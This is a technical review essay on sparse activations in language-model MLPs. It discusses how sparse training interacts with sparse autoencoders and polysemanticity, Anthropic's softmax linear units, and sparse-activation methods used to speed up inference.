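An SAE also has to learn the list of vectors, which the classical theorems take as given. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse this problem for SAEs without an L1 penalty, assuming that the true features are independent and that their directions are arranged as in the toy models. They find that an SAE generally fails to recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse. If the SAE has exactly as many entries as there are features, the correct dictionary is the only optimal one (apart from the order of its entries) in the limit where almost no token has more than one active feature.

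This supports sparse training less than it first seems to, because Cui and colleagues mean the sparsity of the features, which they describe as something that training can't control. If "this text is in French" is true of 5% of tokens, an L1 penalty on the MLP doesn't change that percentage. The penalty can change only whether and how the model represents the feature.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that SAE entries become polysemantic when features often occur together, even if the features are not correlated. For example, two independent features that each appear on half of all tokens will appear together on a quarter of them. Making the model's neurons sparser doesn't change how often these features occur together in the data.

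A sparsely trained MLP allows a direct test of recovery, because the experimenter knows the true output vectors and which neurons were active. One can train an SAE on the MLP's outputs, find the dictionary vector closest to each neuron's output vector, and average the cosines. This average, the mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS), should fall as $k$ rises. Korznikov and colleagues made a measurement of this kind on their top-k models.

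A high MMCS would show that the SAE had found the neurons, which anyone with access to the weights can already see. The problem is clearer with transcoders, because a plain ReLU MLP has the same form as a transcoder. A transcoder at least as wide as the MLP can therefore copy it neuron by neuron, with an NMSE of 0 and the same L0, even if every neuron is polysemantic. One could test whether a better score comes from copying by making the transcoder narrower than the MLP, or by limiting its L0 to well below the MLP's. If the sparse model's advantage then disappears, copying is a likely explanation.

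### Few active neurons can still represent many concepts

A layer with sparse activations can represent each concept by a combination of active neurons. Suppose a layer has six neurons, exactly two of which are active on each token. There are 15 possible pairs, so the layer can represent 15 concepts, one at a time. Each neuron belongs to five pairs, so it is active for five unrelated concepts. With 8,192 neurons, of which $k=8$ are active, there are about $5\times10^{26}$ possible combinations.

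Elhage and colleagues showed with toy models that neurons can be polysemantic even when they are rarely active. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron handled one feature when the features were common. When each feature was present on only one input in 1,000, all the neurons were highly polysemantic, even though about 90% of inputs contained no features. Bricken and colleagues argue that the usual language-modelling loss can favour polysemantic neurons even when activations are very sparse.

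This is a stronger objection to reading neurons directly than to training a dictionary on them. In the six-neuron example, an SAE could have an entry for each of the 15 pairs. If both neurons in a pair have an activation of 1, the pair's entry reconstructs the vector with a coefficient of about 1.41, while two single-neuron entries need coefficients that add up to 2. The SAE's L1 penalty therefore favours entries for the concepts over entries for single neurons.

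If sparse training gives each concept its own neuron, most entries in a dictionary trained on the neurons' activations should each match a single neuron, and AutoInterp scores should be about the same for entries and neurons. If the model instead represents concepts with combinations of neurons, many entries should draw on several neurons and score higher than individual neurons do.

### Sparse neurons still write to a crowded residual stream

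Even if every neuron responded to one concept, 8,192 output vectors couldn't all be orthogonal in 256 dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between the vectors. With these numbers, it implies that when one neuron is active at strength 1, the squared readings along the other 8,191 directions add up to at least about 31 on average, compared with 1 along its own direction. Most of these readings are small, but later layers still have to filter them out. A penalty on MLP activations makes this interference less frequent because fewer neurons are active at once, but it doesn't add dimensions.

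Every layer adds to the residual stream, so 20 layers with eight active neurons each would put 160 neuron vectors in it. The stream would also contain the attention outputs, which a penalty on the MLPs doesn't make sparse.

Sparse training should therefore help most with a transcoder or an SAE trained on a single MLP's output, and less with an SAE trained on the residual stream. The difference should grow with depth, as more layers add their outputs to the stream. Testing this would require training dictionaries in more than one place. If SAEs on the residual stream improved just as much, something other than easier recovery of the active neurons would have to explain it.

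### How an L1 penalty can put two features on one neuron

In superposition, neurons are polysemantic because the model has more features than dimensions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes a second cause, incidental polysemanticity, which can occur even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. In the paper's model, an L1 penalty on the activations helps produce it.

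Their network has $n$ features and $m\ge n$ neurons, and learns to reproduce its input when one feature is present at a time. At the start, random weights connect each feature weakly to all the neurons. If $w$ is the size of one of these weights and $\ell$ is the length of the feature's whole weight vector, then (leaving out interference between features and a constant factor) the weight grows at the rate

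$$(1-\ell^2)\,w-\lambda$$

The reconstruction loss contributes a term proportional to $w$, while the L1 penalty subtracts the same $\lambda$ from every weight. With $\ell^2=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.01$, weights above 0.1 grow and weights below 0.1 shrink. As $\ell$ approaches 1, this threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until the feature depends on a single neuron. That neuron is usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

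Two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the larger weight wins. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output removes the interference, so nothing pushes them apart and the neuron keeps both. Opposite signs occur half the time, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

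$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons when $m=256$ and 4 when $m=4{,}096$. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the formula fitted fairly well. Making the layer wider therefore reduces the number of polysemantic neurons only gradually.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The features in the experiment never occur together, and if they did, the interference might separate them. This kind of sharing also requires neurons that can be negative, which the experiment allows because its hidden layer has no ReLU. It can't happen in a plain ReLU MLP, but two features could share a neuron this way in a gated MLP, where the up value can make the neuron's activation negative.

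This kind of polysemanticity may do little harm to a dictionary, because the two features point in opposite directions and an SAE can have a separate entry for each. The SAE fails only when both features are present, because they partly cancel. In an example from Cui and colleagues, two such features have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is the difference, 0.2, and the SAE outputs strengths of 0.2 and 0.

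Since the sharing depends on the random initial weights, a researcher could train the same sparse gated model from several random seeds and check whether the same concepts share a neuron each time. If the sharing is incidental, the pairings should differ between seeds, and wider models should have fewer of them. Describing each neuron's positive and negative activations separately should also raise its AutoInterp score.

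### A dictionary may look cleaner because the model represents less

An L1 penalty can also remove features altogether. Elhage and colleagues found that adding one to their toy models eliminates superposition but raises the loss. They interpret this as the penalty removing features below a threshold of importance, especially features that don't line up with a neuron. Such features have a larger L1 norm for the same Euclidean length, so they have to be more useful to be kept.

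Sparse training could improve a dictionary's reconstruction score simply by removing weak features from the model. Suppose that on a typical token a model represents 10 features with strength 1 and 40 with strength 0.2, all in orthogonal directions. The total squared length is $10+40\times0.04=11.6$. A dictionary with an L0 of 10 can capture the strong features but misses the weak ones, leaving a squared error of 1.6, or about 14% of the total. If sparse training removes the 40 weak features, a dictionary with the same L0 can reconstruct everything. The error disappears because the model has lost four fifths of the features it represented on that token, even though the dictionary is no better at separating features.

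A sparsity penalty might improve dictionary scores by suppressing useful features. Comparing models at equal prediction loss partly guards against this, because losing useful features should raise the loss. But a wider sparse model might match a dense model's average loss by predicting common text better and rare text worse. Experimenters should therefore compare the loss on rare names and facts separately. If suppression explains the better dictionary scores, the sparse model should do worse on these tokens.

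Another check is to choose a set of weak or rare features in advance and train probes, which are small classifiers that detect a feature from the model's activations. If the probes detect fewer of these features in the sparse model, that would be evidence of suppression. Linear probes alone wouldn't be conclusive, because Shi and colleagues point out that a nonlinear probe may still recover a feature that a linear one reads poorly.

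## Why did Anthropic turn from sparse training to dictionaries?

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing how they trained language models. By October 2023 they had abandoned this approach for sparse autoencoders, because they had found that neurons can stay polysemantic even when activations are as sparse as possible. They traced the problem to the loss used to train language models.

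### Softmax linear units

The first attempt, from June 2022, was a new activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, argued that avoiding superposition during training, if possible, would be easier than dealing with it afterwards. They replaced the MLP's usual GELU with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\text{softmax}(x),\qquad \text{softmax}(x)_i=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

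SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by the neuron's softmax share, which depends on the whole layer, whereas GELU multiplies it by a factor that depends only on that input. The shares add up to 1, so neurons with large inputs leave little for the rest. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

This competition favours features that line up with single neurons. SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature spread over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength. SoLU's activations aren't strictly sparse, though, because the output is exactly zero only where the input is zero.

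On its own, SoLU made the models predict text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by following SoLU with layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales a vector to a standard size. They then trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Each performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its size, which in most cases meant a difference in loss of at most about 0.01, on losses of 1.6 to 3. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent difference on other tasks.

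To find out whether neurons in SoLU models were easier to interpret, some of the authors rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages on which it was strongly active. If a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, they marked the neuron as interpretable. They rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes.

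In the models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and 60% with it. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%, or 20 neurons and 25. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, but the gap in the smaller models is too large and consistent to be chance. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the benefit shrank, but they suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in two minutes.

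LayerNorm may explain part of the improvement. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

### What layer normalization let through

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation. (It usually also applies a learned scale and offset, which don't matter here.) Multiplying the whole vector by a positive constant doesn't change the result, so when SoLU makes a feature small, LayerNorm can scale it back up.

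For example, a layer might have eight neurons and two features. Feature A gives the first neuron an input of 4, and feature B gives each of the first four neurons an input of 2. Both input vectors have length 4.

| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, then seven 0s | 3.55, then seven 0s | 2.65, then seven of −0.38 |
| B | four 2s, four 0s | four of 0.44, four 0s | four 1s, four of −1 |
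| A and B | 6, three 2s, four 0s | 5.63, three of 0.03, four 0s | 2.65, three of −0.37, four of −0.39 |

After SoLU, feature B's vector has a length of 0.88, compared with 3.55 for feature A's. After LayerNorm, both have a length of 2.83, so later layers receive B as strongly as A.

Someone studying the first neuron could easily miss this. Elhage and colleagues examined activations before LayerNorm, where the neuron's value is 3.55 for A and 0.44 for B. Its strongest activations would all come from A, so it would pass the test as a neuron for A. After LayerNorm, its value is 2.65 for A and 1 for B.

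When both features are present, B almost disappears. Its other three neurons end up only 0.02 above the neurons that B doesn't use, compared with a difference of 2 when B is alone. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features, in which features aligned with single neurons dominate when present and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active.

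The formula also shows that the softmax denominator has no effect on the model's predictions. It divides every coordinate by the same number, which LayerNorm cancels:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x))=\text{LN}(x\odot e^{x})$$

A model with the activation function $x\,e^x$ followed by LayerNorm would make the same predictions, but its activations before LayerNorm would look different.

Elhage and colleagues also looked for hidden features in their models. One author sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, passages that didn't fit this description were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but the pattern is what we would expect if LayerNorm restores suppressed features.

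It is less clear how much of the recovery in performance came from those features. Elhage and colleagues had originally added LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and those effects could also have improved performance. They came to believe superposition accounted for at least part of the improvement. They still considered SoLU a net gain because it let them understand many neurons they couldn't before, especially in the first layer.

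They later became more pessimistic about the test. A neuron can be monosemantic when strongly active and polysemantic when weakly active, they explain in a note added to the paper, particularly if training encourages clean strong activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues judged that SoLU may make some neurons more interpretable while making others less so.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network. One way to do so is weight-sparse training, which sets most of the model's weights to zero. This can make the computations behind particular tasks much easier to trace, but it needs substantially more compute than ordinary training, and researchers have struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond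 tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### One active neuron, several features

Bricken and colleagues initially expected that they could train models without superposition, but that these models would be much worse at predicting text. Even a model too weak for practical use would have been valuable for research. They tried several ways of making activations sparse, up to one-hot activations, where only one neuron is active at a time.

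One-hot activations rule out superposition, because features can't share overlapping combinations of neurons. Yet individual neurons could still be polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present on each token, and each is always followed by its own next token.

The model trains on cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models, which is $-\ln p$ when the model gives probability $p$ to the correct next token. Without the neuron, the model can only give each of the four tokens a probability of 1/4, for a loss of $\ln 4\approx1.39$. With it, there are two main options:

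- **The neuron is on only for A.** The model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on. When it is off, three tokens remain possible, so each gets a probability of 1/3. The average loss is $\frac14\times0+\frac34\ln3\approx0.82$.
- **The neuron is on for A and B.** Two tokens are possible whether the neuron is on or off, so the loss is always $\ln2\approx0.69$.

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss. The arithmetic is correct if the four features are equally common, which is implicit in the example.

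We can check how much depends on that assumption. If the neuron is on for a fraction $q$ of tokens, it lowers the loss by

$$-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The reduction in loss is largest when $q$ is one half. If A becomes more common while the other three stay as common as each other, a neuron for A alone gives a lower loss than a shared neuron once A is present on more than 40% of tokens. Few features of language are that common. A neuron for a single feature that appears on 1 token in 1,000 lowers the loss by only about 0.008, while one shared by 500 such features could lower it by 0.69.

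This kind of sharing is worse for a later dictionary than superposition is. In superposition, two features have different directions, which an SAE may be able to separate. In the example, A and B produce the same activation, so an SAE trained on the neuron's activations cannot distinguish them. Very strong sparsity pressure could therefore make a dictionary worse. Under milder pressure, several neurons are active at once, so A and B can still produce different combinations.

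### Why a dictionary avoids the problem

SAEs train on squared error, which gives a different result in the example. Suppose the model has to output 1 for the correct token and 0 for the other three, with squared error as its loss.

If the neuron is on only for A, the output is exact when A is present. Otherwise the best output is 1/3 for each remaining token, with an error of $(2/3)^2+2(1/3)^2=2/3$. The average error is $\frac34\times\frac23=0.5$. If the neuron is on for A and B, the best output is always 1/2 for each of two tokens, which also gives an error of 0.5. The polysemantic neuron therefore has no advantage under squared error. If A is even slightly more common than the other three equally common tokens, a neuron for A alone gives the lowest error.

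This matches Bricken and colleagues' general claim that squared error can be equal for monosemantic and polysemantic solutions, or lower for monosemantic ones. They concluded that changes to the architecture couldn't make a language model fully monosemantic, because language models don't train on squared error. An SAE does, so its sparsity penalty can discourage superposition in the dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues found that standard dictionary learning methods had significant problems with overfitting. They also worried that the stronger methods, which search for the best coefficients for each activation vector, might recover features that the language model can't access. They chose SAEs partly because an SAE resembles an MLP layer and should have similar limits, and partly because SAEs can be trained on very large datasets.

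Their case against sparse training still leaves open the combined approach, learning a dictionary from a moderately sparse model.

### Does the argument hold for wider layers?

The example has one neuron for four features. Suppose the layer instead has three neurons, and at most one can be on at a time. The layer then has four possible states, because all three neurons can also be off. The model can use one neuron each for A, B and C and represent D by leaving all three off, which lowers the loss to zero. The loss would be higher if any neuron responded to two features.

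The same calculation works for larger layers. With 1,000 equally common features and 99 neurons, at most one of which can be on, there are 100 possible states. If each neuron fires for one feature, the other 901 features share the state in which all neurons are off, and the loss is $0.901\times\ln901\approx6.13$. If each neuron instead fires for 10 features, the loss is $\ln10\approx2.30$. But with 999 neurons, each feature can have its own state, and the monosemantic solution has a loss of zero, the lowest possible.

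The argument therefore applies when a layer has fewer neurons than useful features. Bricken and colleagues describe a tradeoff between representing more features polysemantically and fewer features monosemantically, but there is no such tradeoff in a wide enough layer. They don't give the models' width when describing the one-hot experiments, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on narrow layers.

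Width alone doesn't make neurons monosemantic if the layer has no limit on how many can be on. Two neurons can represent all four features by being both off, only the first on, only the second on, or both on. The loss is zero, although each neuron is on for two features. This code averages one active neuron per token, whereas the monosemantic solution with three neurons averages 0.75. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the monosemantic solution, provided that active neurons have the same strength in both solutions and the layer has a third neuron.

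Two obstacles remain in real language models. The number of features may be far larger than any practical number of neurons. Separating features also lowers cross-entropy loss only when it improves the model's predictions. If "this text is in French" and "this text is in Spanish" led to the same next-token predictions, a model with one neuron for both would have the same loss as a model with separate neurons, however wide the layer.

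In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested width directly, although with squared error. They trained networks to recover 512 features compressed into 64 dimensions. With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, 5 had two, and the other 4 had neurons that were mostly monosemantic.

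Jermyn and colleagues steered training towards monosemantic solutions by giving the neurons negative biases at the start, so that they needed a stronger input to become active. This worked about as well as penalizing activations directly. Networks with more neurons also had more monosemantic ones, but they needed more compute. When the researchers tried to reduce that compute with simple forms of sparsity, the loss rose substantially.

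Jermyn and Schiefer also co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, which reports that later work on more realistic tasks did not reproduce the equal losses. The toy networks therefore show that wide layers can have mostly monosemantic neurons, but not that a language model can have them without a higher loss. Researchers, including Korznikov and colleagues, have since trained much wider top-k language models.

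### Doubts outside Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues, who developed SAEs for language models at about the same time, had similar doubts about sparse training. They listed several ways of encouraging sparsity during training, including L1 penalties on activations. One of their two reasons for learning a dictionary after training instead was that it is difficult to train a state-of-the-art model with such constraints, for which they cited the SoLU paper. That paper did find a large loss in performance without LayerNorm, but models with LayerNorm performed as well as ordinary ones and took less than 1% longer to train.

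The second reason was that sparsity doesn't always make a model more interpretable. As evidence, Anthropic cited *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021), which concerns attention rather than MLP neurons. Attention gives each position in a text a weight, and researchers had hoped that setting most of the weights to zero would show which words determined the model's decision.

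Meister and colleagues tested this on three text-classification tasks, two about sentiment and one about topic, using transformers and BiLSTMs, an older type of network. They replaced softmax in the attention mechanism with functions that can give exact zeros. Attention weights apply to internal vectors, each of which may already combine information from many words, so they scored how widely the influence on each vector was spread across the input words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. Average scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with ordinary attention and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparse attention. Knowing which vectors the model attended to therefore didn't identify a small set of important words.

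On film reviews, they also found that as attention became sparser, its weights matched separate measures of each word's importance less well. They write that sparser attention spread importance over more words, but the correlations they report are negative, between about −0.4 and −0.9. By their own definition of the sparsity parameter, that would mean importance became more concentrated.

Meister and colleagues' results are at most indirect evidence about L1 penalties and top-k rules in MLPs, because they didn't test MLP activations or language models. Later work on attention has been more favourable. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make a trained model's attention sparse while preserving its original pretraining loss. The model then used fewer attention heads, and fewer connections between them, for particular tasks. This doesn't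 contradict Meister and colleagues, since a simpler set of connections can still carry information that mixes many words.

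## How sparse have models been made for faster inference, and at what cost?

Anthropic's researchers wanted sparse activations because they hoped to understand neurons, but engineers want them for faster inference. A neuron with an activation of exactly zero adds nothing to the MLP's output, so a computer can skip the arithmetic for it. Engineers have trained language models in which more than 99% of MLP activations are zero, with a prediction loss about 2% higher than without a sparsity penalty.

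### Sparsity without a penalty

Transformers with ReLU develop sparse activations even if nothing in the training loss encourages sparsity. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found this in language and vision models, at every depth, and on both training data and new data. Larger models had a smaller share of active neurons. When the researchers made the activations even sparser with a top-k rule, the models became better calibrated and less sensitive to corrupted inputs.

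The same natural sparsity appeared in networks trained on random labels or random inputs. Random inputs contain no concepts to learn, so a small number of active neurons is not evidence that each neuron represents a concept.

Some recent models use squared ReLU, which squares the output of ReLU and is therefore zero for the same inputs. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, tracked the sparsity of one such model, with 162 million parameters, during training. It began at about 50%, because random weights make a neuron's input negative about half the time, and quickly rose to 82%. *BitSparse* also reports an average of 92.73% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, a finished 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. The average varied little with the text, and the lowest across 256 batches was 91.76%. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) also reports more than 90%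 zeros with squared ReLU.

Gated MLPs with ordinary ReLU behave similarly. In a model that Cetin and colleagues trained without a penalty, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active on a token, which is about 84% sparsity. (They describe it as "more than 20%", which is true but far too low.)

Most developers gave up these zeros when they adopted gated MLPs with SiLU, which predict text slightly better. Many SiLU activations are still small, and Szatkowski and colleagues tested how many of them a model can do without. Their rule keeps the largest activations in a vector until they make up a chosen share of the total absolute value. If the share is 90% and the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the rule keeps the first three and sets the other two to zero.

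A model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity that preserves at least 99% of its task performance. It tends to be higher in larger models, but Lomeli and colleagues cite a value of at most 40% for a model with 8 billion parameters. Discarding small activations after training therefore gives much less sparsity than ReLU models reach by themselves.

### How much computation zeros save

Suppose that a gated MLP has input width $D$ and $H$ neurons. Each of its three matrices then needs $HD$ multiplications per token. The computer has to apply the whole gate matrix to find out which gate values are zero. If a share $s$ of them are zero, it can skip the same share of the up and down matrices, so the total cost is

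$$HD+2(1-s)HD=(3-2s)HD$$

A dense MLP costs $3HD$, so the compute ratio is

$$\frac{3HD}{(3-2s)HD}=\frac{3}{3-2s}$$

With $s=0.9$, the ratio is $3/1.2=2.5$, so the sparse MLP needs 2.5 times fewer multiplications than the dense one. The ratio can't exceed 3, because the MLP always has to multiply by the full gate matrix.

Most of the possible saving therefore comes from making the first 90% of activations zero. Going from 90% to 99.5% raises the ratio only from 2.5 to 2.97. That increase matters much more to someone trying to interpret the neurons, because in a layer of 5,632 neurons it reduces the number active on a token from about 563 to 28.

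A plain MLP has only two matrices and has to apply the first in full, so its ratio is $2/(2-s)$, which is about 1.8 at 90% sparsity and can't exceed 2.

These ratios count multiplications, not time. GPUs are designed for dense matrices, and a program that skips zeros has to keep track of where they are, so sparse programs can run slower than dense ones. Processing several tokens at once also reduces the saving when each token activates different neurons, because the computer has to load the weights of every neuron that any token activates. If each of eight tokens activated a random 10% of the neurons, together they would activate about 57%.

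### Replacing the activation function in a trained model

In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced relufication, which replaces a trained model's smooth activation function with ReLU and continues training. They applied it to Falcon, which used GELU, and Llama, which used SiLU. Both models became much sparser and quickly recovered their performance.

The distribution of the neurons' inputs hardly changed during this short extra training, so the share of inputs that were already negative in the original model roughly predicts the final sparsity. This suggests that relufication mostly turns small negative outputs into exact zeros and does little to change which neurons the model uses.

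To get more zeros, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed shifting the inputs before applying ReLU, so that a neuron is active only if its input exceeds some threshold $b$:

$$h=\text{ReLU}(z-b)$$

For example, if a neuron's inputs follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, ordinary ReLU outputs zero 69% of the time. Subtracting 1 from the input first raises this to 93%, but also lowers every remaining activation by 1.

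Lomeli and colleagues note that relufication gave much less sparsity in gated MLPs than in plain ones. Cetin and colleagues summarize several later methods that tried to increase it. TurboSparse applies ReLU to the up value as well as the gate, so a neuron is active only if both are positive. ProSparse combines finetuning with a threshold that sets weak activations to zero. Q-Sparse uses a top-k rule with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rule in the backward pass. Units outside the top k therefore still get a gradient, unlike those in the top-k models described earlier.

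### Sakana AI and NVIDIA: a penalty from the first step

Cetin and colleagues trained sparse models from scratch, with ReLU on the gate and a fixed L1 penalty on the product of gate and up values. The models range from 0.5 to 2 billion parameters and from 8 to 38 layers, with 5,632 neurons in every layer. They were trained on 10 to 40 billion tokens of web text, slightly more than the compute-optimal amount for each size. For each sparse model, the researchers trained a dense one with the same settings but no penalty.

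They tried eight penalty coefficients, from zero to $10^{-4}$, on the model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares their recommended coefficient, $2\times10^{-5}$, to no penalty and to the two remedies for dead neurons. Speed is measured when processing input text, relative to the ReLU model without a penalty.

| 1.5B model | Active neurons per layer | Prediction loss | Task accuracy | Speed |
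|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% | −0.5% |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% | baseline |
| ReLU, penalty from the start | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% | +17.9% |
| The same, with dead neurons reinitialized | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% | +19.1% |
| ReLU, delayed penalty | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% | +1.9% |

With 29 of 5,632 neurons active, sparsity is about 99.5%. The loss rises by 0.042, or 1.9%, which Cetin and colleagues consider negligible. It is 0.057 higher than the loss of the SiLU model, which is closer to what most developers use. These differences may not matter to someone who wants a faster model, but a fair comparison of dictionaries would have to remove them.

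Dead neurons don't seem to explain the higher loss, because reinitializing them left it essentially unchanged.

Sparsity hardly changes task accuracy at any size. The dense and sparse models both average 40.4% at 0.5 billion parameters. Their respective averages are 44.6% and 44.7% at 1 billion, 46.4% and 46.2% at 1.5 billion, and 49.1% and 48.8% at 2 billion.

Each average covers seven multiple-choice tests, which are too noisy to detect a small loss of ability. The smallest sparse model scored 1.9 points higher than the dense one on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 3.6 points lower on the easier of two sets of science questions. On CommonsenseQA, all eight models scored between 18.6% and 22.3%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Prediction loss is a more sensitive measure, and sparsity does increase it.

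The recommended coefficient is also close to the point where accuracy starts to fall. In Cetin and colleagues' results, accuracy at $3\times10^{-5}$ fell from 46.4% to 44.8% with gated MLPs and from 46.6% to 44.7% with plain ones, although they write that there was essentially no drop in task performance up to that coefficient.

Larger models became sparser at the same coefficient, with the average number of active neurons per layer falling from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. This happened even though averaging the penalty over layers makes its push on each activation nearly five times weaker with 38 layers than with 8. But the larger models also trained on more text, so model size may not be the only cause. Lomeli and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which natural sparsity depended on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size.

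Sparsity also varies with depth. In the 28-layer model, the first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked around layer 6. Without a penalty, it peaked around layer 13. With the strongest penalty, it peaked twice, near the start and in the last layer. A researcher choosing a layer for a dictionary therefore can't assume that the layer is as sparse as the model's average.

### How the zeros became faster models

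Cetin and colleagues wrote their own GPU programs to gain speed from these zeros. A GPU divides a large matrix multiplication into small tiles and computes them separately. Older sparse formats pack the nonzero values of a whole row together, so packing has to wait until the GPU has computed all of the row's tiles. Their format packs each tile as soon as the GPU has computed it, and a second program then uses the packed values for both the up and down matrices.

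Training is harder than inference because it also requires storing activations for the backward pass, and the number of active neurons varies widely between tokens. The researchers store activations in a compact form for tokens with few active neurons and keep a dense backup for the rest.

Processing input text became 17.0% faster in the smallest model and 20.5% faster in the largest, and the energy used per token fell by 12–17%. Training was 1.5% slower for the smallest model but 21.9% faster for the largest, partly because the sparse model used less GPU memory, which allowed larger batches. The gains were larger on a cheaper GPU, where dense multiplication is slower.

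The speedup of about 20% is much smaller than the compute ratio of 2.97 at this sparsity. This is partly because the ratio covers only the MLP, while the measured speed covers the whole model, including attention. GPUs are also much less efficient at sparse arithmetic than dense. At the recommended coefficient, plain MLPs gained 11.2% and gated ones 17.9%, which is consistent with the smaller maximum compute ratio of plain MLPs.

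### Meta: sparsity after ordinary pretraining

Lomeli and colleagues pretrain a SiLU model on about 80 tokens per parameter and then make it sparse, a method they call model casting. They replace SiLU with R-S+, which is zero for negative inputs, and add an L1 penalty on the gate values, adjusting its coefficient to target 90% sparsity. After another 80 tokens per parameter, they lower the learning rate over the final 20 tokens per parameter. The dense baseline keeps SiLU and trains for just as long.

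These are the results for a model with 0.81 billion parameters:

| Training after the switch | Sparsity | Prediction loss | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | none | 2.145 | 1.00 |
| ReLU, no penalty (relufication) | 76% | 2.159 | 2.00 |
| R-S+, no penalty | 69% | 2.153 | 1.84 |
| R-S+ with L1 penalty | 89% | 2.160 | 2.48 |

Reaching 89% sparsity raised the loss by 0.015, or about 0.7%. That is well beyond random variation, since the losses of dense models of this size that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 0.002. Relufication raised the loss by almost the same amount but reached only 76% sparsity. Its sparsity stayed between 75% and 79% however long the researchers continued training. A shifted ReLU also reached 79%.

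The penalty accounts for this advantage, because without it R-S+ is less sparse than ReLU. The relufied models had no penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether R-S+ would still be better if both had one.

The model needs time to adapt to the new activation function. When the researchers switched just before the final phase, the gap in loss was 0.036 instead of 0.015. Even with the longer schedule, the sparse model didn't fully catch up. Its loss after 180 tokens per parameter was 2.160, about the same as SiLU models reached after 120 (2.162) or 140 (2.161). At this size, 90% sparsity therefore required roughly 30–50% more training to reach the same loss.

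Performance fell more in other models. Average accuracy on 12 tasks fell by 0.4 points in Meta's own model but by 1.6 points in Qwen3-1.7B, an existing model that the researchers adapted in the same way. Qwen's loss rose from 1.843 to 1.875. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token already used only two of eight experts, a target of 90% raised the loss by 0.083.

Training for sparsity still works better than discarding activations after training. At the same loss, model casting had a compute ratio of 2.0, compared with 1.4 for both the rule of Szatkowski and colleagues and TEAL, which sets values below a fixed threshold to zero. Lomeli and colleagues also argue that casting raises critical sparsity from below 40% to nearly 90%. That comparison is rough because the first figure is for a 1% fall in task performance and the second is for a 1% rise in prediction loss.

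To get past the limit of 3, they also designed a gate with fewer parameters. It replaces the gate matrix with the product of two much narrower matrices, plus a fixed matrix with a single 1 in each row. They use the saved parameters to add neurons. This design raises the limit to 13.5. At 89% sparsity, the 0.81-billion-parameter model reached a ratio of 5.83, with a loss 0.93% above the baseline. In a model with 5.79 billion parameters, the loss rose by 0.65%.

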